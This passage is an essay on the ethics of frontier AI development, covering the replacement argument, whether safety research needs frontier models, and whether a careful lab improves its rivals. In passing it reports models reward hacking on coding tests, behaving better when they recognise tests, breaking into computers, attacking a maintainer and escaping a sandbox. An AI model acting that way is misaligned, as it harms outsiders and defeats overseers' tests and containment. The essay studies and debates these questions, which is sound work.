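Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its project, he left, but almost nobody followed him and the work continued. A project that people start for fear of a rival can continue after the rival drops out.

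### Who would take the company's place

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and a few months later he announced xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. The founders of all three companies had reasons to distrust existing developers, but they cannot all have been the most careful, and together they added three competitors to the field.

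More competitors can add to the danger even when the newcomers are careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry splits into more firms, more of a fixed pool of resources goes towards speed. A new company could therefore raise the risk even if it brought in no new money.

It is also hard to say which developer is the most careful. A ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI by how often their models attacked outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises would have reversed within a few months.

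The second premise also requires a guess about what Anthropic's current staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that the comparison must account for their alternatives. Some of the staff might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made the company more careful or just faster. Others might have worked for governments or universities.

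### The first Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

The third premise had an unusually direct test in 2022. By Anthropic's account, it trained the first version of Claude that spring. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning* (TIME, 2024) that the company, then roughly 50 people, decided that summer whether to release it. Amodei feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept Claude for internal safety testing. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

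Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He was more positive in February 2026, when, according to NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion of Anthropic's strategy suspected that the restraint hadn't worked. The commenter thought there was about a 30% chance that news of Claude had leaked to OpenAI, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration.

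*Anthropic vs OpenAI long-running feud shaping the future of AI*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, supports part of this claim. Four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman, who told staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible. They released it two weeks later. The sources are anonymous. OpenAI already had people working on a chat interface and a "super-assistant", so the rumours probably changed the release date more than the product.

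If this account is right, Amodei and the commenter both have a point. The boom might have started about three months earlier than it did if Anthropic had released Claude at the end of the summer. It would have started about three and a half months later than it did if Anthropic had not existed and OpenAI had kept to March 2023. The third premise depends on the comparison with a world without Anthropic, which here counts against the company.

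Another participant in the 2023 discussion argued that the blame belonged to OpenAI, because OpenAI chose to release a product and generate the hype. That is fair to Anthropic, but a company that trains a frontier model can expect its rivals to learn of the model, and should count their reaction among the effects of its work.

A few months' difference in one launch date may not matter much, but Anthropic and OpenAI have kept pushing each other. Daily Sabah reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own, Codex.

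### The charge against the founders

Some critics in the AI safety community go further. They believe that Anthropic's founders, before they started the company, had already brought powerful AI years closer. Anthropic says that several of its founders developed scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably with size and training data, and that the team then led the effort to train GPT-3.

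By Hao's account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as it could but not release it immediately, so that it would have time to work on safety before competitors caught up. Yet the team published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results in 2020, so competitors could see what to try, and OpenAI began selling access to the model that June. DeepMind then shifted resources towards language models. At least one early Anthropic employee considers Hao an unreliable source on the company.

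Anthropic answers partly by pointing to its conduct since then. It said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Amodei acknowledges many mistakes, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, accepts that its researchers played a meaningful role in accelerating AI. He also mentions some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to not pushing the frontier. He writes that breaking such a commitment would count against Anthropic, but he distinguishes a broken promise from a sincere reluctance that later gave way. That reluctance has clearly given way, since Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model in March 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2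 led the rankings in November 2026. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 strategy document, Matuschak writes that the document does not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees would face, or how the company's actions would affect other labs.

A company in first place can hardly claim that it does little to speed up the field. A better defence admits that it does, but argues that something else outweighs the harm. Carlsmith makes this argument. He thinks that frontier companies are well placed to do certain useful things, such as studying dangerous behaviour in their models and publishing the evidence, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. But he is wary of any account in which Anthropic does these things at a crippling commercial cost.

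### What this means for the share of risk removed

The premises of the replacement argument yield an estimate of s, the share of risk removed in the waiting formula. Call the total risk with the company present 100 units, of which d units come directly from its own systems. If it left, other developers would take up a fraction r of that work, and their version would be k times as dangerous. The company's presence also adds a units by making rivals hurry, and removes b units through its safety research and its influence on rivals. Then

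s = [d × (1 − r × k) + a − b] ÷ 100.

| Assumptions | d | r | k | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful rivals fill the whole gap | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less careful rivals fill the whole gap | 20 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Equally careful rivals fill half the gap, and the company speeds up the field | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Less careful rivals fill half the gap, and the company speeds up the field but does a lot of good | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 20 | −0.05 |

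All these numbers are invented. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile when s was above 0.15, so only the company in the third row should hold back. The companies in the second and fourth rows would make the world more dangerous by leaving. A company that wants to stay can make s negative by modestly changing inputs that nobody can measure, and it usually makes the estimate itself.

The value of s also depends on which decision is being judged. Had Anthropic's founders never started the company, the field might have had less competition for years. If Anthropic closed now, rivals could hire its staff, rent its computing power and keep using what they have already learned from it. One contributor to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* expects that if Anthropic paused, its safety research would basically collapse because it could no longer afford the computing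 power, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind might not do any more safety research than before. So s could have been clearly positive for the decision to start the company and still be close to zero for a decision to stop now. A founder who was wrong to start a company may therefore be right to keep it going.

### "It makes no difference"

Suppose that s really is zero. Philosophers have long debated whether that makes it acceptable to take part. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover proposes counting a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable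 one.

Replacement is a harder case, because another person would do all the harm anyway. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse, but he thought people who use it overlook side effects, such as making it easier for others to take part. This seems a real concern about a company known for caution, since it may attract talented people who would have refused to build frontier AI anywhere else.

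In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter changed the outcome, so judging each only by the difference they made implies that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If five developers are each dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its own exit would not prevent it, but all five belong to the responsible group.

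Parfit's principle has less force against a company with a negative s. Such a company resembles someone who joins a gang of gunmen to spoil their aim. This defence works only if their aim gets worse, and it seems odd coming from a company at the technological frontier, which resembles the best shot in the gang.

Bernard Williams doubted that better consequences settle the matter. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, a chemist with a young family who can't find work. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that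 we can't ask a person to set aside the convictions his life is built on whenever other people's plans make it efficient to do so.

George has a much better excuse than an AI company does, even for someone unpersuaded by Williams. George would fill a post that already exists and do good by working slowly, whereas Anthropic added a laboratory and, according to Amodei, influences its rivals most when it leads. On the other hand, George's weapons are useful only for killing, while AI could cure diseases. Carlsmith accepts that AI has benefits but doesn't think they currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks only the possibility that someone else will build it could justify trying.

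### Imposing risk on people who did not agree to it

Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, so consent can't be necessary for every risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes close to meeting this condition, because most pedestrians also use vehicles, nearly everyone benefits from transport, and the law limits what drivers may do. Frontier AI fits it much less well, because a few companies create a risk that everyone bears and still decide most of the limits themselves.

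A company with a negative s might reply that it imposes no risk, since it leaves everyone safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% without the company and 10% with it. Anyone who trusted those figures and cared about survival would want the company to exist. But perhaps four of those ten percentage points come from the company's own systems, and in some of those cases everyone would have lived if it had stayed out. The company would then be preventing some disasters and causing others, based on an estimate by people who profit from its conclusion.

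Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic's legal structure lets it "do the right thing" when its business affects people who never consented. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against profit. A separate trust appoints some of those directors. Perrigo points out that a small, unaccountable group still holds the power.

The good expected effects of taking part may make it better than abstaining, but they don't entitle a company to decide for everyone, and the company should be trying to hand that decision over. A surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious patient, who can't be asked, but the public can give or refuse consent, and governments can act for it. Carlsmith similarly thinks that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. He supports efforts to prevent it, but he doesn't conclude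 that Anthropic should shut down by itself.

### Deciding whether to work there

Carlsmith's choice resembles George's. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he believes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined Anthropic anyway, to help design Claude's character. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He says that even a firm answer wouldn't settle whether he should work there, because an employee tends to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect.

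The replacement argument works differently for an employee than for a company. When someone turns down a job, another applicant usually takes it, so an ordinary engineer adds only the difference between the two of them. This reduces the engineer's responsibility for harm and credit for good equally. An engineer who dismisses the danger by saying "they would have hired someone just as good" therefore can't consistently claim to make a difference to safety from inside. Carlsmith avoids this inconsistency by claiming to be especially well suited to the work. If he is, he is hard to replace and bears more responsibility for how it turns out.

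A critic replied that the post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to reach the opposite conclusion. The critic also said he had ignored the option of opposing such companies, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. The first complaint is weak, because a person can think a company dangerous without thinking that every job there adds to the danger. The second is better but overstated, since Carlsmith does discuss restraint and argues that people inside a company can promote it too, by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with his own alternatives, which is the comparison that matters, because someone with his skills would have done other work if he had turned Anthropic down.

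Carlsmith took some precautions. He can write about AI without the company's approval, unless he is writing about his own work there, and he intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another reader asked why he would accept shares, since he could lose a great deal of money if his work showed that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider as he learned more. An Anthropic employee wrote that holding shares had hardly ever seemed to affect their judgement, and someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The replacement argument doesn't support accepting the shares, because Carlsmith could do the same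 work without them and would have one less reason to conclude that Anthropic should carry on.

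## The claim that safety research needs frontier models

A careful company has a stronger case for being at the frontier if it can do something there that nobody could do elsewhere. In its 2023 strategy document, Anthropic cites safety research, and calls the need to do this research on frontier systems "a major reason Anthropic exists". But studying a powerful model, owning one and hurrying to build the next add different amounts of risk, so a reason for doing one may not justify the others.

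### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic wrote that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that researchers need to see how methods and faults change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must produce compelling evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to require large models.

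Studying some faults does seem to require a capable model. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, cites a 2025 finding that models recognise tests and behave better in them, and that the effect grows with scale. Researchers can't study how models behave after recognising a test by using a model too weak to recognise one.

Other faults appear in much smaller models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left loopholes in the coding exercises, so that a model could pass by, for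 example, ending the program before the checks ran. After one of the smallest models learned to cheat, it misbehaved in 65% of runs of a test about framing a colleague, though its average over six tests was 12.8%.

A fault that Anthropic had found in Claude also turned up, less consistently, in a model far below human level, and the work did not require access to Anthropic's newest model. The institute's team suggests that bigger models might show the fault more clearly. It also says that not having Claude's weights and training details had held up its follow-up work.

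The argument that some methods need large models has better support. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that he and others had written about the method at OpenAI in 2018. He said the quality of the models had limited attempts to use it, because a person can't judge an incoherent debate.

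A more recent example is AI that does safety research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, in models small enough to train on a single chip in about half an hour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A much weaker agent might have failed, but the experiment only required using Opus 4.8, so a group that didn't own the model could have run it. The experiment also covered only faults that public benchmarks already measure. Where people have to judge the results themselves, an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

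Results on how faults change with scale are mixed. Chen and colleagues' fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on, but Golechha and colleagues found no steady trend across sizes. When they described the loopholes in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved more than the 7-billion one in the worst runs, at 6.4% against about 4%. When the models had learned about the loopholes from training documents, the larger model misbehaved less, at about 6% against 11%. Nobody could predict a frontier model's behaviour from these numbers, so Anthropic has a point that someone must study the large models directly.

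Researchers can also follow one model through its training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave a model different beliefs about what its grader wanted and measured how far its behaviour followed them. Apollo Research reports a sensitivity of 40%, compared with 24% for a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Customers don't normally have access to such checkpoints, so the study needed a developer's cooperation. Yet six of the eight researchers worked at Apollo Research, which doesn't build frontier models.

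The most persuasive evidence of danger has come from frontier models, as Anthropic expected, but not always from the companies that own them. The UK AI Security Institute discovered Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer in its own testing, which required only access to the model.

Some evidence does depend on a developer's private records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of the break-ins by Claude models. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. An outsider couldn't have run these searches without Anthropic's files, but Anthropic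 may have noticed the missing set only because it was preparing to share transcripts with METR.

Researchers can also create a dangerous model deliberately. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so to see how badly the model could behave. A sceptic can dismiss such a demonstration more easily than an unplanned break-in, because the researchers created the fault themselves. In 2023 Anthropic intended to train dangerous traits only into models too weak to do serious harm. This precaution is sensible, but it limits how much such experiments can prove about stronger systems.

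### Studying, owning and racing

Anthropic argued in a footnote that safety researchers need more than access to other companies' models through an API, the interface that lets customers send text to a model and get text back. To work on interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, it wrote, a group has to develop AI systems internally.

The footnote is right about the API, but it omits the options between API access and developing one's own model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can examine its internals and train it further. Golechha and colleagues did reinforcement learning on models they had not built, and Apollo's researchers studied a model's training without owning it.

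An organisation that owns a model still has the advantage of holding the training data, checkpoints and logs, and doesn't need anyone's permission. Anthropic also argued that research alone isn't enough, because an organisation must know how to build the latest safety findings into real systems quickly. One commenter on Anthropic's document agreed, and thought that acquiring this knowledge would take years of work with frontier models. This is a good reason for careful people to run a model that many customers use, but that model doesn't have to be the most capable in the world, and its successor doesn't have to arrive within months.

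At the time of the podcast interview, frontier models cost around $100 million. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Amodei what Anthropic would do once rivals were spending $10 billion on a training run. Amodei said that if the frontier became too expensive, the company should work with somewhat less advanced models, but he doubted that this would be very valuable or that researchers would learn fast enough. Another option was to find the money and accept the trade-offs. He also thought that serious danger might by then lead companies or governments to slow scaling, which he would support.

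He conceded that interpretability was perhaps the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models, although strong models had started to help explain weak ones. Anthropic thought interpretability was the method most likely to reveal that a pessimistic scenario was true, so that part of the search for evidence had so far depended little on being at the frontier.

### Other ways to do the research

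Companies could give outsiders deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators can often query a model but not look inside it, get days rather than weeks to work, and often can't verify what the company tells them. The paper proposes three levels of access, the highest of which includes the model's internals and comprehensive information about the model. Embedded evaluators could learn even more, since they would have roughly the same access as an employee. But unless a law determines who gets access, the company decides, and it could turn away the researchers most likely to find something embarrassing.

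Open-weight models don't have this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they allow research on a model's parameters that an API can't support, and that other groups can check the results. It also concedes that reproducing a model's training takes the data and code as well as the weights. After four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to conceal an objective, the company rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it so that others could test their auditing methods.

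In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and most late-2026 estimates are between three and seven months. For a research programme that lasts years, this is a short delay. The more serious objection to releasing weights is that nobody can withdraw them afterwards, and criminals get the same weights as researchers. For models above a safety threshold, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only verified researchers download the weights, or having them work in a sandbox, an environment that the model can't leave. This would keep many of the research benefits, but OpenAI's agents have escaped from a sandbox, so researchers would need a more secure one.

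Publicly funded laboratories could do safety research without training their own frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute already tests companies' models and runs its own experiments on open ones. In a 2023 discussion, Jack Clark of Anthropic supported the National AI Research Resource, an American plan for shared computing power, as a way for more people to analyse increasingly large models for safety. A public laboratory can run and modify a large model for far less than it costs to train one, and training its own frontier model would make it another competitor.

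A company could also stay just behind the leader. One participant in the 2023 discussion recalled hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be close enough to the front to keep its research relevant, without taking the lead and speeding up the race. The participant found the strategy plausible but noticed that the newly released Claude seemed to be ahead of other public models. Claude models have since topped the rankings several times.

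Safety research can be done almost as well on the second-best model as on the best, because a fault in the leading model will probably also appear in one that scores a point or two lower. Amodei wants to lead because a leader has more influence on its rivals, but also says that a company that is behind still has some influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission to argue against also racing to superintelligence.

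All of these alternatives rely on someone else to build frontier models, but this is not a serious objection to them. Safety research is urgent mainly because frontier models exist or soon will. If nobody built them, there would be much less danger to investigate.

### Explaining today's models first

Anthropic argued that it needed larger models partly because it expected them to surprise it. The critic who wanted it to stop scaling in 2023 and explain how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4 replied that a developer that expects surprises from larger models should not be building them. The critic added that a developer that can't understand and control its present systems gives no reason to think it will manage with stronger ones.

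Some people compare trying to align very advanced AI now to trying to make jetliners safe while everyone still flies turboprops. A commenter on the 2026 essay *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* replied that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet either, and that researchers have a collection of engineering tricks when they should have a science like aerodynamics. On this view, AI development should stop until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful current systems, then advance one step and stop again.

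Taken literally, this may be too much to ask. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists might never agree that they understand a large neural network. A more practical rule would require a developer to predict, before training a model, how it will behave in a set of dangerous situations, and to train the next model only if the predictions were about right. The developers would probably have predicted badly in 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, attempts to deliver malicious code nearly disappeared between two Anthropic models but became common across three OpenAI models.

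The essay raises the possibility that alignment research can't get further without more advanced AI. Another commenter replied that a pause would be an easy way to find out. The commenter argued that little effort has gone into theoretical work so far, and that if researchers did turn out to need stronger models, developers could resume and raise capability slowly. This reply works well if every developer pauses, but a company that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors while finding out.

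### What to do with extra time

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time". Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believed that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

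Part of this claim is persuasive. If the world will tolerate only a limited delay, the delay should come when researchers can learn the most per month. Bostrom reasons in roughly the same way. In 2023, nobody could have learned why agents break into other companies' computers, because no agent could do it yet.

But the comparison with bacteria is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's justification for working at the frontier in 2023, which was that safety researchers could learn a lot there. In the podcast interview that August, Amodei said that trying out safety methods on existing systems revealed ten new ideas and ten new ways for things to go wrong. If so, researchers could have made good use of six more months with those systems. If the models really were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them, most of the benefit of Anthropic's frontier research was still to come, even though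 the company was already contributing to the race.

Simple organisms can also be worth studying. Biologists learned much of what they know about genes from bacteria, even though bacteria reveal nothing about psychology. Golechha and colleagues call their small misaligned models "model organisms" for this reason. Amodei also now says that slowing down would give the public time to deliberate about how society uses AI. Legislators could have used that time in 2023 too, even if the models were primitive.

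The new position changes what the research argument supports, whether or not the 2023 judgement was right. In 2023, Anthropic could say that researchers lacked models worth studying and that someone careful should build them. If the models of 2026 are an almost endless source of insight, researchers are short of time, and a stronger model released in three months makes the shortage worse because it adds another system to examine before anyone has finished with the last one.

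It is uncertain how long the present models would keep researchers busy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small requires many years. Both periods are far longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted so far. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland's median projection is that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it were kept up throughout.

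Safety research still provides a reason to build stronger models eventually, because current models may lack the faults that matter most. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's models probably try to please the grader for its own sake, whereas a later model might do so as a means to some other goal. Researchers hope that studying the present behaviour will teach them about the more dangerous kind. If it doesn't, they will need a more capable model, but they will learn more from it if they have finished studying the previous one and have time to examine the new one before it is replaced.

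The need for better AI research assistants doesn't justify hurrying either. Claude Opus 4.8 already outperformed experienced people on ten measurable faults, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. For faults that nobody can measure yet, a stronger assistant would be useful only if people could tell whether its answers were right.

Amodei continues to reject a pause. His stated reasons are that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. These reasons do not include the claim that safety researchers need a better model to study.

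## The claim that a careful leader improves its rivals

Amodei's other argument for staying at the frontier is that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. He calls this a race to the top, which he defined in November 2026 as setting an example of responsible development and relying on "market-like forces" to make rivals follow it. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. If it works, a company can reduce the danger from systems it had no part in building, and this reduction could outweigh the danger the company adds itself.

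### Recruits, customers and the press

The simplest way for a company to improve its rivals is to publish safety methods that work. Rivals can then adopt them without repeating the research and without outside pressure.

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates accept its offers because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its importance. The practice would still spread in that case, so a bigger limitation is that candidates can reward only what they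 can see from outside. A rival might satisfy them by publishing a document similar to Anthropic's.

Customers mostly reward safety they notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in the 2025 essay *Don't rely on a race to the top*. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly too. But no customer can tell that a model has become slightly less likely to help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the people this protects never bought the product.

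Some evidence suggests that customers reward a principled refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, a summary of Axios reporting. But OpenAI took the business rather than copying the refusal, making its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

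Press coverage and public ratings may also have some effect. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, and its chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and four of the nine companies graded in July 2026, including xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer the survey.

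### What spread, and in what order

| Practice | Who started | Who followed |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, Meta after 17 months, at least 12 companies in all by November 2025 |
| Filters that block help with biological weapons | Anthropic, by its own account, with stricter safeguards from May 2025 | Some other developers |
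| Industry body to test models before release | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in talks by September |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, with narrower access, in November |
| Data on how well successive models predict text | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 |

Safety frameworks are the best evidence of imitation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says it had set out to encourage such frameworks.

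Government pressure probably explains more of the later adoption. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. In 2026, five American developers published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The two explanations overlap, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the voluntary frameworks when writing their rules.

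Other labs have also influenced Anthropic. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Demis Hassabis's July essay prompted the talks about an industry body, before the alarm of September. OpenAI released its prediction data about two weeks before Anthropic did. Anthropic may well be the most frequent source of new practices, but the industry would still have had some new practices without it.

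### A copy under close inspection

The embedded evaluators are the best-documented case. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and ongoing access like an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within two and a half hours, too fast for recruits or customers to have had any influence. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz describes a public frightened by talk of extinction and legislators who thought a crackdown would win votes. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Shared alarm therefore seems to explain why the companies agreed that week, but imitation better explains what OpenAI agreed to, since Amodei had proposed the employee-like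 access.

At the end of the month, six AI companies also signed a White House accord on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). When OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November, it cited the accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this is probably a retreat to a weaker commitment, but welcomes a step that nobody had forced OpenAI to take.

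The terms were narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may explain publicly how such limits affect their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December the restrictions threatened to leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

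OpenAI copied Anthropic's practice of letting METR work inside the company, but weakened it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's team there has employee-like access. At OpenAI, METR's first alignment assessment covers only the company's largest training run, within agreed limits.

Anthropic's version has weaknesses of its own. More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. The day the letter came out, Anthropic announced Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it can meet that condition only if little of this work involves Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)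 says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. If rivals treat this arrangement as the standard, they will copy its conflicts of interest too.

### How far apart the developers are

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of about 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, by the figures in eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute gave these grades to five of the American developers:

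| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Anthropic leads OpenAI most in governance and accountability. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, the area that matters most in a pessimistic scenario, so OpenAI has little to learn from Anthropic there.

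The grades are limited evidence. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that discloses more can score higher without behaving more safely. They also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's break-ins.

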